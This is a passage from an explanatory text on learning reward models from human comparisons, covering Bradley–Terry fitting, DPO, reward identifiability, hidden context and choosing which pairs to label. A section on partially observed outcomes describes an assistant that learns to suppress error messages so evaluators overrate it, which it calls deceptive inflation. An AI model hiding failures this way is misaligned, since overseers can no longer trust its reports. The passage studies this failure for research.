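A reward model for text usually starts as a pretrained language model. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the language model summarises the text so far as a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns this list into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the list has 8,192 entries, and the new layer can be a weighted sum of them. If the rest of the network stays fixed, fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two lists, as Liu and colleagues explain. More often, training adjusts the whole network.

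The network processes each answer in a comparison separately, with the prompt placed before it. The output at the answer's last token is its reward, and the difference between the two rewards goes into the logistic loss. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the standard method discards the outputs at all earlier tokens.

Developers traditionally train a reward model for only one pass over the data, because the network has enough capacity to memorise individual comparisons. *RLBFF* (2025) still does this for its Bradley–Terry model. However, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a second pass improved accuracy in some configurations, while a third brought no strong benefit.

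Memorisation also affects how developers train on rankings. OpenAI asked people to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which is quicker than asking about every pair. Nine answers give 36 comparisons, and each answer appears in eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled these comparisons into the dataset separately, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. OpenAI instead put all comparisons for a prompt into one update and averaged their losses. The network then processed each answer only once, and its accuracy on new comparisons improved considerably.

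The last step is to choose a zero point for the rewards, because the comparisons do not determine one. OpenAI shifted the rewards so that human demonstrations averaged 0. Christiano and colleagues also rescaled theirs to a constant standard deviation, which keeps their scale steady as the reward model changes during training.

### The experiment that established the method

The 2017 experiments on simulated robots and Atari games used feedback from humans and also from a program that answered every question correctly according to the hidden true reward. This separated the limits of the method from the effects of human error.

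Agents on the robotics tasks did slightly better when trained with 1,400 artificial comparisons, twice as many as people made, than when trained on the true reward. This may be because the reward model rewards any behaviour that usually leads to high reward, so the agent gets useful feedback earlier. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the artificial ones to equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged robot, where they were better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

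In the games BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 perfect comparisons generated by a program brought agents close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. Agents also improved a lot on Space Invaders and Breakout, but never came close to that standard. Agents trained on human comparisons often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer comparisons from the program. However, each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so the differences between people and the program are uncertain.

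The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which made rallies very long.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019 to continue texts in a given style, and Stiennon and colleagues used it for summaries in 2020. InstructGPT extended it to the much wider range of requests that users sent to OpenAI. The loop between collecting comparisons and training the policy also became less continuous. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between answers from policies trained on demonstrations, and only some involved policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

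### Mistakes and disagreements

The Bradley–Terry model already allows for errors, but it assumes they become vanishingly rare as the gap in reward grows. People also press the wrong button or lose concentration, however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of responses were random, which changes the predicted probability to

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 0.9 σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) + 0.05.

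Suppose the reward model scores one clip 5 points above another and a tired person picks the worse one. Without the correction, the gradient has size 0.99, which pushes the reward model strongly toward fitting this mistake. With the correction, the size falls to 0.11. The correction has little effect when the label is right. People could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a win for each, or say they could not compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair.

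Reviewers also differ in skill. A simple model of this multiplies the reward gap by a number β, so that P = σ(β × gap). A careful reviewer has a high β, and one who guesses has β = 0. If β is the same for every comparison, the fitted rewards are the true ones multiplied by β, and their order is correct.

Disagreement about what makes an answer good is a harder problem. The people who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 73% of the time. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed a dataset in which several people rated the helpfulness of the same answer from 0 to 4. For 43% of answers, the ratings differed by at least two points, and for 24% they included both low and high ratings. Much of this disagreement looks like a real division of opinion, since small errors around a shared view would rarely produce two separate groups of ratings.

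The likelihood does not distinguish disagreement between reviewers from inconsistency within each reviewer. If 60% of reviewers always prefer short patches and 40% always prefer thorough ones, the fitted reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The gap is the same if every reviewer slightly prefers short patches and chooses them 60% of the time. A policy trained on this reward favours short patches in both cases, although in the first case this goes against the preference of 40% of reviewers every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal such groups and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

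### Training the policy directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the Bradley–Terry likelihood without fitting a separate reward model. It relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's starting probability π₀(y|x) by exp(r(x, y)/τ) and divides by a constant Z(x). Solving this for the reward gives

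r(x, y) = τ log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + τ log Z(x).

Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Putting the remaining terms into the logistic loss gives, for each comparison,

loss = −log σ(τ log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − τ log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]).

Everything in this formula is a probability that the language model can compute, so ordinary gradient descent can fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

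If the policy originally proposed a one-line fix 10% of the time and a rewrite 90% of the time, and training makes them equally likely, the fix's probability has grown by a factor of 5 and the rewrite's has shrunk by a factor of 1.8. With τ = 1, the implied reward gap is log 9, or 2.2, so the trained policy is right if reviewers prefer the fix 90% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the same change implies a gap of only 0.22, which means reviewers prefer the fix 55% of the time.

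DPO replaces two stages of training with one and does not need to generate new answers during training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) concludes that DPO is more stable and needs less tuning. It also cites studies in which a reward model combined with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT, did better than DPO when well tuned.

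Basic DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset, whereas a reward model trained on the same pairs can score thousands of new answers that the policy generates during training. Developers using DPO can compensate by repeatedly collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers. A separate reward model is also convenient for best-of-N, which requires scoring the candidates.

Unanimous preferences cause another problem, which Azar and colleagues identified in 2023. If one answer beats another every time, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their rewards goes to infinity. DPO then pushes the losing answer's probability towards zero whatever the value of τ, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the starting policy. The reward gap also tends to grow in an explicit reward model, but developers can limit that model's rewards before they train the policy.

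### Preferences that no reward can reproduce

Both methods depend on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of A beating B and of B beating C determine the odds of A beating C. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap in reward is about 1, so the model predicts that A beats C with probability σ(2), or 88%. Real preferences need not fit this pattern. Reviewers might prefer A to B because it is clearer, B to C because it is faster, and C to A because it comes with better tests.

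*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an exact test of whether any reward function fits a set of choice probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of choosing one answer over another, log[p/(1 − p)], equal the reward gap between them, so the log odds around any closed loop of answers must sum to zero. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, the log odds sum to 2.5, so no reward function fits. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) shows that for a symmetric cycle like this one, the model can only predict 50% for every pair.

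Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 32 models remained. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds, against 2.5% expected from chance, and fewer than 1% of simulated datasets without real cycles reached 4.2%. The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts. The Bradley–Terry model is therefore false for these votes, but the error is small. The best-fitting rewards lose about 0.003 bits of information per vote, and less than half of that remains after a correction for noise. However, the votes rank whole models across many prompts and people. This pooling can itself create cycles, and the results are weak evidence about individual answers.

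When real preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, training still produces a reward function. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that this function defines the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preferences, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The rewards therefore depend partly on which comparisons the designer collected.

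An example from Xing shows that a Bradley–Terry fit can rank answers wrongly even when the majority is right on every pair. Suppose A is the best patch, B the second best and C the worst. B and C are written in the same style, so reviewers easily see that B is better and choose it 88% of the time. A is written differently, which makes its advantages hard to notice, so it beats each of the others only 60% of the time. Over 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times and B wins 128 times. When all pairs are compared equally often, the fit ranks answers by total wins, so it puts B first. More labels in the same proportions would make the wrong ranking more certain.

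Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry assumption holds if, for each prompt, one source produces the winner and another independently produces the loser, so a designer can guarantee it by building the pairs this way. The fitted reward is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the first source is to write an answer than the second. But if a large model writes all the winners and a small one all the losers, this reward measures how much an answer resembles the large model's work, which can be a poor estimate of the true reward even when the Bradley–Terry fit is perfect.

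Another reply is not to use a single reward. Munos and colleagues model the probability that one answer beats another and treat training as a two-player game, looking for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the 70% cycle, that policy picks each of the three patches a third of the time. This is sensible if people's preferences are cyclic. But if the cycle comes from inattention, the policy reproduces people's mistakes, because even a better model of their choices doesn't show what they would choose after careful thought.

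### When the right order is enough

The logistic curve is also an assumption. If people's errors are normally distributed, for example, the probability of a choice follows a slightly different S-shaped curve, as in Thurstone's model. Sun and colleagues argue that getting the curve wrong often does not matter, because a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. Best-of-N picks the same answer whether the rewards are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 300.

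This allows simpler methods. A hinge loss, one of several alternatives that *Skywork-Reward* (2024) tried, drops the probabilities and requires only that the winner's reward exceed the loser's by a fixed margin. Sun and colleagues ignored the pairing. They trained an ordinary classifier to predict whether an individual answer was a winner or a loser, then used its log odds as the reward.

They compared the classifier with a Bradley–Terry model in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets. An existing reward model, called the gold reward model, stood in for the true reward and labelled the comparisons with varying amounts of noise. Each fitted model then chose the answer it scored highest out of 500. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifier did better with noisier labels. If all the disagreement among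 InstructGPT's labellers were independent error, their 73% agreement would imply that about 16% of labels were wrong, a noise level at which the classifier did better.

The Bradley–Terry model did worse even though the simulated annotators made mistakes according to a logistic curve, which matches its assumption. But the reward models tested were small and trained on fixed features from a language model, so the result may not hold when the whole network is trained.

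The argument from ordering is also weaker for reinforcement learning. Under a KL penalty, the size of the gap between two answers' rewards determines how far training shifts their relative probability and which prompts the policy improves on most. A reward model that ranks answers correctly but gets the gaps wrong can therefore be fine for best-of-N and still distort training.

### Predicting a range of rewards

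Several recent designs predict a distribution of rewards for each answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* has the language model assign a probability to each rating on a fixed scale, using its existing output layer. The probability that one answer beats another is the chance that a rating drawn for the first exceeds one drawn for the second. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the ratings are continuous and every answer's distribution has the same Gumbel shape, shifted up or down.

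Reward distributions can represent a divided audience and cyclic preferences. Suppose patch A is equally likely to get a reward of 2, 4 or 9, patch B 1, 6 or 8, and patch C 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B in five of the nine possible combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. All three distributions have a mean of 5, so a designer who trains a policy on the means loses the cycle.

The new method's reported accuracy gains over earlier reward models range from 2.9% to 7.4%. Many of those models start from different language models, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the distributions.

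Wang and colleagues provide a better-controlled test. They keep a language model fixed and replace its scalar output layer with a small diffusion network, which gradually turns random noise into a reward. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of possible rewards. Across five benchmarks, this model averaged 66.2, compared with 62.3 for a scalar model with the same training data and underlying language model. However, that language model was already a reward model and had scored 64.3 with its original scalar layer, so the diffusion network improved on it by only 1.9 points.

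The predicted distributions carry some information about disagreement. They had several peaks for 63% of the answers that people had rated both low and high, but also for 38% of the answers whose ratings differed by no more than one point. The spread of the distributions was more useful for spotting unreliable judgements. Discarding the 30% of helpfulness comparisons with the most uncertain predictions raised accuracy from 81% on all comparisons to 88% on the rest.

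A conventional scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 76.9 on the same benchmarks. It has about as many parameters as the diffusion model but uses different training data and a newer language model. Its lead over the diffusion model is far larger than any gain from changing the output layer.

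## What human feedback leaves undetermined

More labels and better networks reduce a reward model's errors, but even unlimited answers to every query would not fully determine the reward. Two reward functions can predict exactly the same feedback yet imply different optimal behavior for an agent. The reward is then only partially identifiable, meaning the data narrow it down to a set of functions but not to a single one.

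### The missing constant

Suppose reviewers compare two patches for each of two bugs. They prefer patch A to patch B 73% of the time on the first bug, and patch C to patch D 88% of the time on the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gaps are about 1 and 2. Rewards of 1, 0, 2 and 0 for A, B, C and D fit these choices, but rewards of 11, 10, 2 and 0 fit them equally well, because nobody compared patches for different bugs. When reviewers only compare responses to the same prompt, their choices don't change if a constant is added to all the rewards for that prompt, so the constant for each prompt remains unknown.

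This unknown constant doesn't affect most uses of a reward model. Best-of-N picks A and C under both sets of rewards. The best policy under a KL penalty is also the same, because the constant cancels when the answers' probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. But a designer who can test only the two lowest-scoring patches would test B and D under the first set of rewards, and C and D under the second. An assistant that could choose which bug to work on would also choose differently under the two sets.

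### Potential-based shaping

In tasks with several steps, a reward function can change much more without changing the best policy. Ng and colleagues described the main case in 1999, which is potential-based shaping. A designer picks any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, with Φ = 0 at states where the task ends. The new reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a is

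R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the coding assistant earns nothing for locating a bug and 10 for then fixing it, and γ is 0.9. The return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the state "bug located" has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0, locating the bug earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and fixing it earns 10 − 5 = 5. The return is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. The assistant gains nothing by repeatedly finding and losing the bug, because losing it earns −5, and 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.

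The potentials cancel in this way along any path, so over a whole attempt, shaping only subtracts the potential of the starting state from the return. No action can change where the attempt started, so the two reward functions rank policies identically, even though they look quite different step by step.

### Which ambiguities are harmless

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), works out which reward functions remain possible even after unlimited feedback, for several kinds of feedback. They call the ambiguity tolerable for a given use if all the remaining functions lead to the same result, such as the same best policy.

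When people compare complete attempts according to the Bradley–Terry model, their comparisons leave the reward undetermined in two ways. The reward can change by potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and any step that the agent can never reach can have any reward. Neither change affects the best policy as long as the environment stays the same. The starting states must share the same potential because people may compare attempts that start in different states. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, a different constant can be added to the rewards for each prompt.

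Comparing short clips can reveal more. If the clips can start anywhere and have any length, including zero, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. If all clips have the same length, adding 1 to the reward of every step does not affect the comparisons. This addition is harmless when all attempts take equally long, but it would reward an assistant that decides when to stop for taking unnecessary steps.

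Under the Bradley–Terry model, reviewers err more often when two rewards are close, so the frequency of their mistakes measures how far apart the rewards are. Reviewers who never erred would reveal only the order. Suppose they rank three outcomes, and the rewards could be 1, 2 and 2.5 or 1, 2 and 300. The assistant can take the middle outcome for certain or gamble on an even chance of the best or the worst. The middle outcome is worth 2 in both cases, but the gamble is worth 1.75 under the first set of rewards and 150.5 under the second, so the order alone does not determine the best action. Asking reviewers to choose between gambles would settle this without relying on their mistakes.

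### When the environment changes

The problem is worse when a reward is learned in one environment and used in another. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, but an expert who chooses actions by their average results reveals only those averages.

Suppose a deployment command works half the time in the training environment. The true reward is 1 if it works and −1 if it breaks the product, so the average is 0. A learned reward of −9 for success and 9 for failure also averages 0 and explains the expert's behaviour equally well. In the new environment, the command works 90% of the time. Its true average reward rises to 0.8, but its learned average falls to −7.2, so an agent trained on the learned reward would avoid a command it should use.

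Skalse and colleagues consider an action whose outcome probabilities change in a new environment. They prove that, for any chosen average reward, some reward function fits the original behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome of an action and not just on the action. Fitting the original behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee accurate rewards in the new environment, but the proof doesn't establish how likely a learning algorithm is to pick such a badly wrong function.

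Comparisons of complete attempts avoid this problem because the evaluator sees whether the command worked, but they still don't determine the reward for steps that no attempt can reach. When Microsoft AI cut network access during training, for example, nobody could learn from those attempts how bad it is to download the published fix. A reward model may well give that step a sensible score, but the score comes from generalisation, not from evidence about the step.

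### From choices to values

All these results assume that the learner knows how rewards produce choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that doesn't. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

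Suppose a reviewer always picks the shorter of two patches. She may prefer short patches and choose well, prefer long patches and choose wrongly every time, or have no preference and pick the shorter one out of habit. All three explanations predict the same past and future choices, so observing her for longer can't show which is right. In general, any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, the process that turns rewards into choices. Without further assumptions, an agent that tries to serve her can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

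Scientists often deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. Any such program can be run to produce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The "habit" account is hardly longer than that, because it consists of the behaviour plus a reward of zero everywhere. A realistic account of someone's values and biases is probably longer. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also adds almost no length, so the account on which she gets everything wrong is about as simple as the one on which she chooses well.

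One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, and in a suitably contrived language the true account would be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this, so their conclusion about simplicity is only semi-formal and covers languages they consider reasonable. Another response is to treat biases as the best use of limited computing power, which would restrict the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this is extremely hard in practice and relies on an assumption they reject, that human goals roughly match evolution's.

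The most practical response is to accept that assumptions are needed and look for good ones. Armstrong and Mindermann point to methods that learn a person's planner by assuming it is close to rational, with some random error. They also observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share assumptions a machine could use.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose the better answer more often than the worse one. This excludes a reviewer who gets everything wrong, and few people would object. Systematic errors are harder to rule out. If reviewers favour patches with confident comments, they may value the confidence, or it may mislead them about whether the patch works. The comparisons look the same in both cases. A designer can use end-to-end tests to check whether the reviewers were misled, but only after deciding that working software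 is all that matters.

### Evaluators who see only part of the outcome

Even a sincere reviewer can reward the wrong thing if she doesn't see everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem using the example of an assistant that installs software and a person who judges its work from the log.

The assistant first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. The total return is 11 if the attempt succeeds and −4 if it fails. The assistant can also suppress error messages by adding a short instruction to the command. A failure then leaves no trace in the log, and its true return is −5 because people dislike concealment.

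A log that mentions only the drivers is therefore ambiguous. Either the assistant stopped, or it failed and hid the failure. Suppose the evaluator considers these equally likely. She values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 she assigns to a visible failure. If the installation succeeds half the time, the three strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | True expected return | Expected return as the evaluator sees it |
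|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on a human evaluator's comparisons favours hiding errors, even though she dislikes concealment and suspects it half the time. More comparisons would only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong ranking. If r is the extra penalty for concealment, training favours hiding errors whenever her suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% here because r = 1. In simulations, trained agents switched to honest logging exactly where this formula predicts.

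Training can also favour the wrong behaviour when the evaluator is more suspicious. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the best strategy is to stop after installing the drivers. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure, she values the log of an assistant that stopped at −4.4. She values trying CUDA and logging the likely failure at −2.5, so training favours a pointless attempt whose main benefit is to show her that no failure is hidden.

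Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better than the optimal policy partly because it makes evaluators overestimate it more. The second is overjustification, in which a policy gives up true reward to keep evaluators from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines the log, and training selects a suboptimal policy that looks better than the optimal one, the selected policy must show at least one of these failures. The result also covers DPO, which learns from the same comparisons. An evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge it correctly on average, but real evaluators know neither the policy nor all the ways it could mislead them.

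A designer could try to correct for what evaluators can't see by including their beliefs in the choice model. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four small simulated cases where ordinary training failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the example in the table, where even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs is not enough. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so feedback can determine only the average return of the two cases. If the evaluator thinks they are equally likely, the true returns of 11 for each produce the same feedback as returns of 1 without suppression and 21 with it. Training that learned the second pair would again make the assistant suppress errors.

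In other cases the correction leaves no such ambiguity, and small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the reward. But the correction still requires finding out what each evaluator believes on seeing each log. It may be easier to show evaluators more of what happened, at least some of the time.

### Different people behind one reward

Feedback can also depend on facts that evaluators know but that aren't in the reward model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call these facts hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). One example is the evaluator's identity, since most reward models receive only the prompt and the answer.

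Their main example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Some users would benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, while the others would rather read something else. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average. But 80% of comparisons favour the response that omits it, so the reward model scores mentioning it ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 below the alternative, and the policy learns to leave it out.

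No algorithm can fix this using the comparisons alone. If low-income users gained only 0.1, mentioning the grant would be worth −0.78 on average, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method can always recover even the order of average rewards from comparisons with hidden context. The order can be recovered in some cases, such as when the hidden facts act like independent random noise of the same kind on every answer.

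When all pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit instead ranks answers by total wins, which voting theorists call the Borda count. This rule gives little weight to intense preferences, which hurts the low-income students but also limits the influence of people with extreme views. It also rewards dishonesty, because a reviewer whose favourite is A and whose second choice is B can help A by claiming that B loses to everything. The choice of aggregation rule is therefore partly political, but people who use the standard method adopt a rule without having to decide on one.

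Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of rewards for each answer and using its spread to show where hidden context matters. One version predicts a normal distribution, and another predicts probabilities for fixed reward levels. Unlike the disagreement among the 500 plant-watering reward models, this spread need not shrink with more data, because it reflects differences between evaluations rather than a shortage of them.

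A test of the idea used a public Anthropic dataset in which people judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models did not have access to which instruction applied. For the version that predicts a normal distribution of reward, the text explained 0.89 of the variation in reward on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture showed that the model had detected the conflict between the two instructions.

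The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness matters for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts when trained on the mixture, 52.4% when trained on helpfulness alone, and 3.7% when trained on harmlessness alone. However, the model trained on harmlessness alone was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted reward distribution penalises answers that are good by one standard and terrible by the other. With fixed reward levels, this method preferred the harmful answer for 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on the mixture. Using the means of the same distributions gave a rate of 32.1%, so the improvement came from scoring by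 the bottom 1%, not from predicting distributions.

Pessimism suits this dataset because avoiding harm should usually take priority, but it would still favor leaving out the Pell Grant advice. Even if the exact gains and losses were known, the worst case would be −1 for mentioning the grant and 0 for leaving it out. A designer can learn from the distribution that people disagree, but not whose interests should count for more. Liu and colleagues list several possible targets, including an average over everyone, a separate reward for each group or person, and a compromise that is robust to disagreement, and they treat the choice as an open problem.

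Estimating the reward for an individual requires information about that person. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of generally good answers in which only one meets a particular user's criteria. The best reward model tested picked that answer 75.94% of the time in its best subject area. The models received no information about the user in the main test, so they could not realistically have reached perfect accuracy. They beat chance partly because personal and general standards overlap. Human raters also scored the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Adding a user's raw history made standard reward models worse because they had not learned to use it.

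### Values inherited from pretraining

When several reward functions fit the data, training still produces only one, and which one depends partly on the pretrained language model the reward model starts from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) showed that this starting point measurably affects the values a reward model expresses.

In one study, ten leading public reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, scored single words as answers to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for the greatest thing, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asked for the worst. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value: agency, which covers individual goals such as freedom and success, and communion, which covers relationships such as love and friendship.

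For the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the negative prompts. The group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), conventionally a medium-sized effect. The ten highest-scoring words included an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

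These ten models also differed in size and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the base model. The researchers therefore checked the original language models and found the same pattern in their word probabilities, even before training to follow instructions. They then trained new reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant.

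It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma. Part of the bias therefore reflects a shortage of relevant comparisons, not an ambiguity that would remain with unlimited feedback. But an additional test included Qwen, an Alibaba model family that favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap to the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons. Two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also still differed strikingly, although their training method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

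One-word answers are a narrow test, and the study did not train policies on these reward models to see whether the differences carry over to longer answers. The results still give designers a reason to test reward models built from more than one base model, because two that agree on ordinary comparisons may differ on questions their training data barely cover.

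## Choosing which comparisons to label

Many comparisons give little information about where a reward model is unreliable, so a designer with a fixed budget may do better by choosing which pairs to label. If the coding assistant writes 16 patches for each of 10,000 bugs, there are 1.2 million pairs of patches for the same bug, and 5,000 labels cover 0.4% of them. Active preference learning uses the current reward model to choose which pairs people judge next. It usually selects pairs in batches and refits the model after each batch is labeled.

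### The information in one comparison

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ, as it is when only a network's last layer is trainable. For two answers whose features differ by d = φ₁ − φ₂, the Bradley–Terry model gives the first a winning probability of p = σ(w·d). Let y be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of the label is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to w is (y − p)d. The Fisher information is the average outer product of this gradient with itself:

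I = E[(y − p)²] d dᵀ = p(1 − p) d dᵀ.

Here d dᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is dᵢdⱼ. Information from separate labels adds up, and with many labels the covariance of the estimated weights is roughly the inverse of the total. A label is therefore worth more when its outcome is hard to predict and when the two answers have very different features, though these two conditions often conflict.

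Suppose the features are reliability and brevity, with current weights of 2 and 1, and three pairs of patches differ only in reliability:

| Pair | Difference in reliability | p | p(1 − p) | Information about the reliability weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch works, the other crashes | 4 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
| Two nearly identical patches | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| One patch is moderately better | 1 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

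One label on the last pair gives about as much information as 20 labels on the first or 42 on the second. Labels on the first pair add little because the better patch is obvious, and labels on the second add little because the patches barely differ. For a single feature, the most informative reward gap is about 2.4, where labelers prefer the better patch 92% of the time.

A near-tie between very different patches is more useful. If one patch is more reliable by 1 and less brief by 2, the reward gap is zero, and the label helps determine the weight of brevity relative to reliability. But weights of 20 on reliability and 10 on brevity would also predict a tie, so a dataset of only such pairs can't determine the scale of the rewards, which matters when training uses a KL penalty.

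The choice of reviewer also affects how informative a label is. If a reviewer's choices follow σ(β × gap), the information from each label includes a factor of β², so on a near-tie a reviewer with twice the β provides four times as much information. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the pair and the reviewer together.

### Rules for choosing pairs

Design-based rules come from the statistics of planned experiments and choose a whole batch of comparisons by its total information. The most common, D-optimality, maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which shrinks the volume of the region where the true weights probably lie. If there are two weights to learn, a batch of one pair labelled twice has a determinant of zero, so maximising the determinant leads to more varied batches.

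Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied D-optimality to the last layer of a reward network, using the current model to estimate p. They compared eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two versions of D-optimality, one of which also counts the information in earlier labels, performed best and most consistently. Labels were also considerably more useful when reviewers could compare answers to different prompts. These comparisons would help determine the unknown constant in each prompt's rewards, although reviewers may find it hard to say whether a good legal memo is better than a good patch.

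A simpler rule picks the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 50%, but some of those pairs don't help the designer choose between reward models. Suppose the designer has two equally plausible models. If both predict 50%, the reviewer's choice favours neither model. If one predicts 95% and the other 5%, the average is also 50%, but the reviewer's choice will strongly favour one of them. Expected information gain separates the two cases by subtracting the average uncertainty of the models' individual predictions from the uncertainty of their combined prediction. It is 0 bits in the first case and 0.71 bits in the second.

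Ensemble disagreement is a cruder version of the same idea. The designer trains several reward models and picks the pairs on which their predictions vary most. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs of clips this way in 2017 and found that the method made results worse on some tasks.

These rules are all designed to learn the reward, but much of it may not affect the agent's decisions. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot has time for only four steps, and either of two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot has to ask only about the apple and the corn.

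Their method samples reward functions that fit the answers so far and finds a good policy for each. It takes the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, then asks the question expected to reduce that uncertainty most. The difference in return is

G(π₁) − G(π₂) = Σ [f₁(s) − f₂(s)] r(s),

where f₁(s) and f₂(s) measure how often each policy visits state s. States that both policies visit equally often cancel, for the same reason that the corridor in long-Y was not worth querying.

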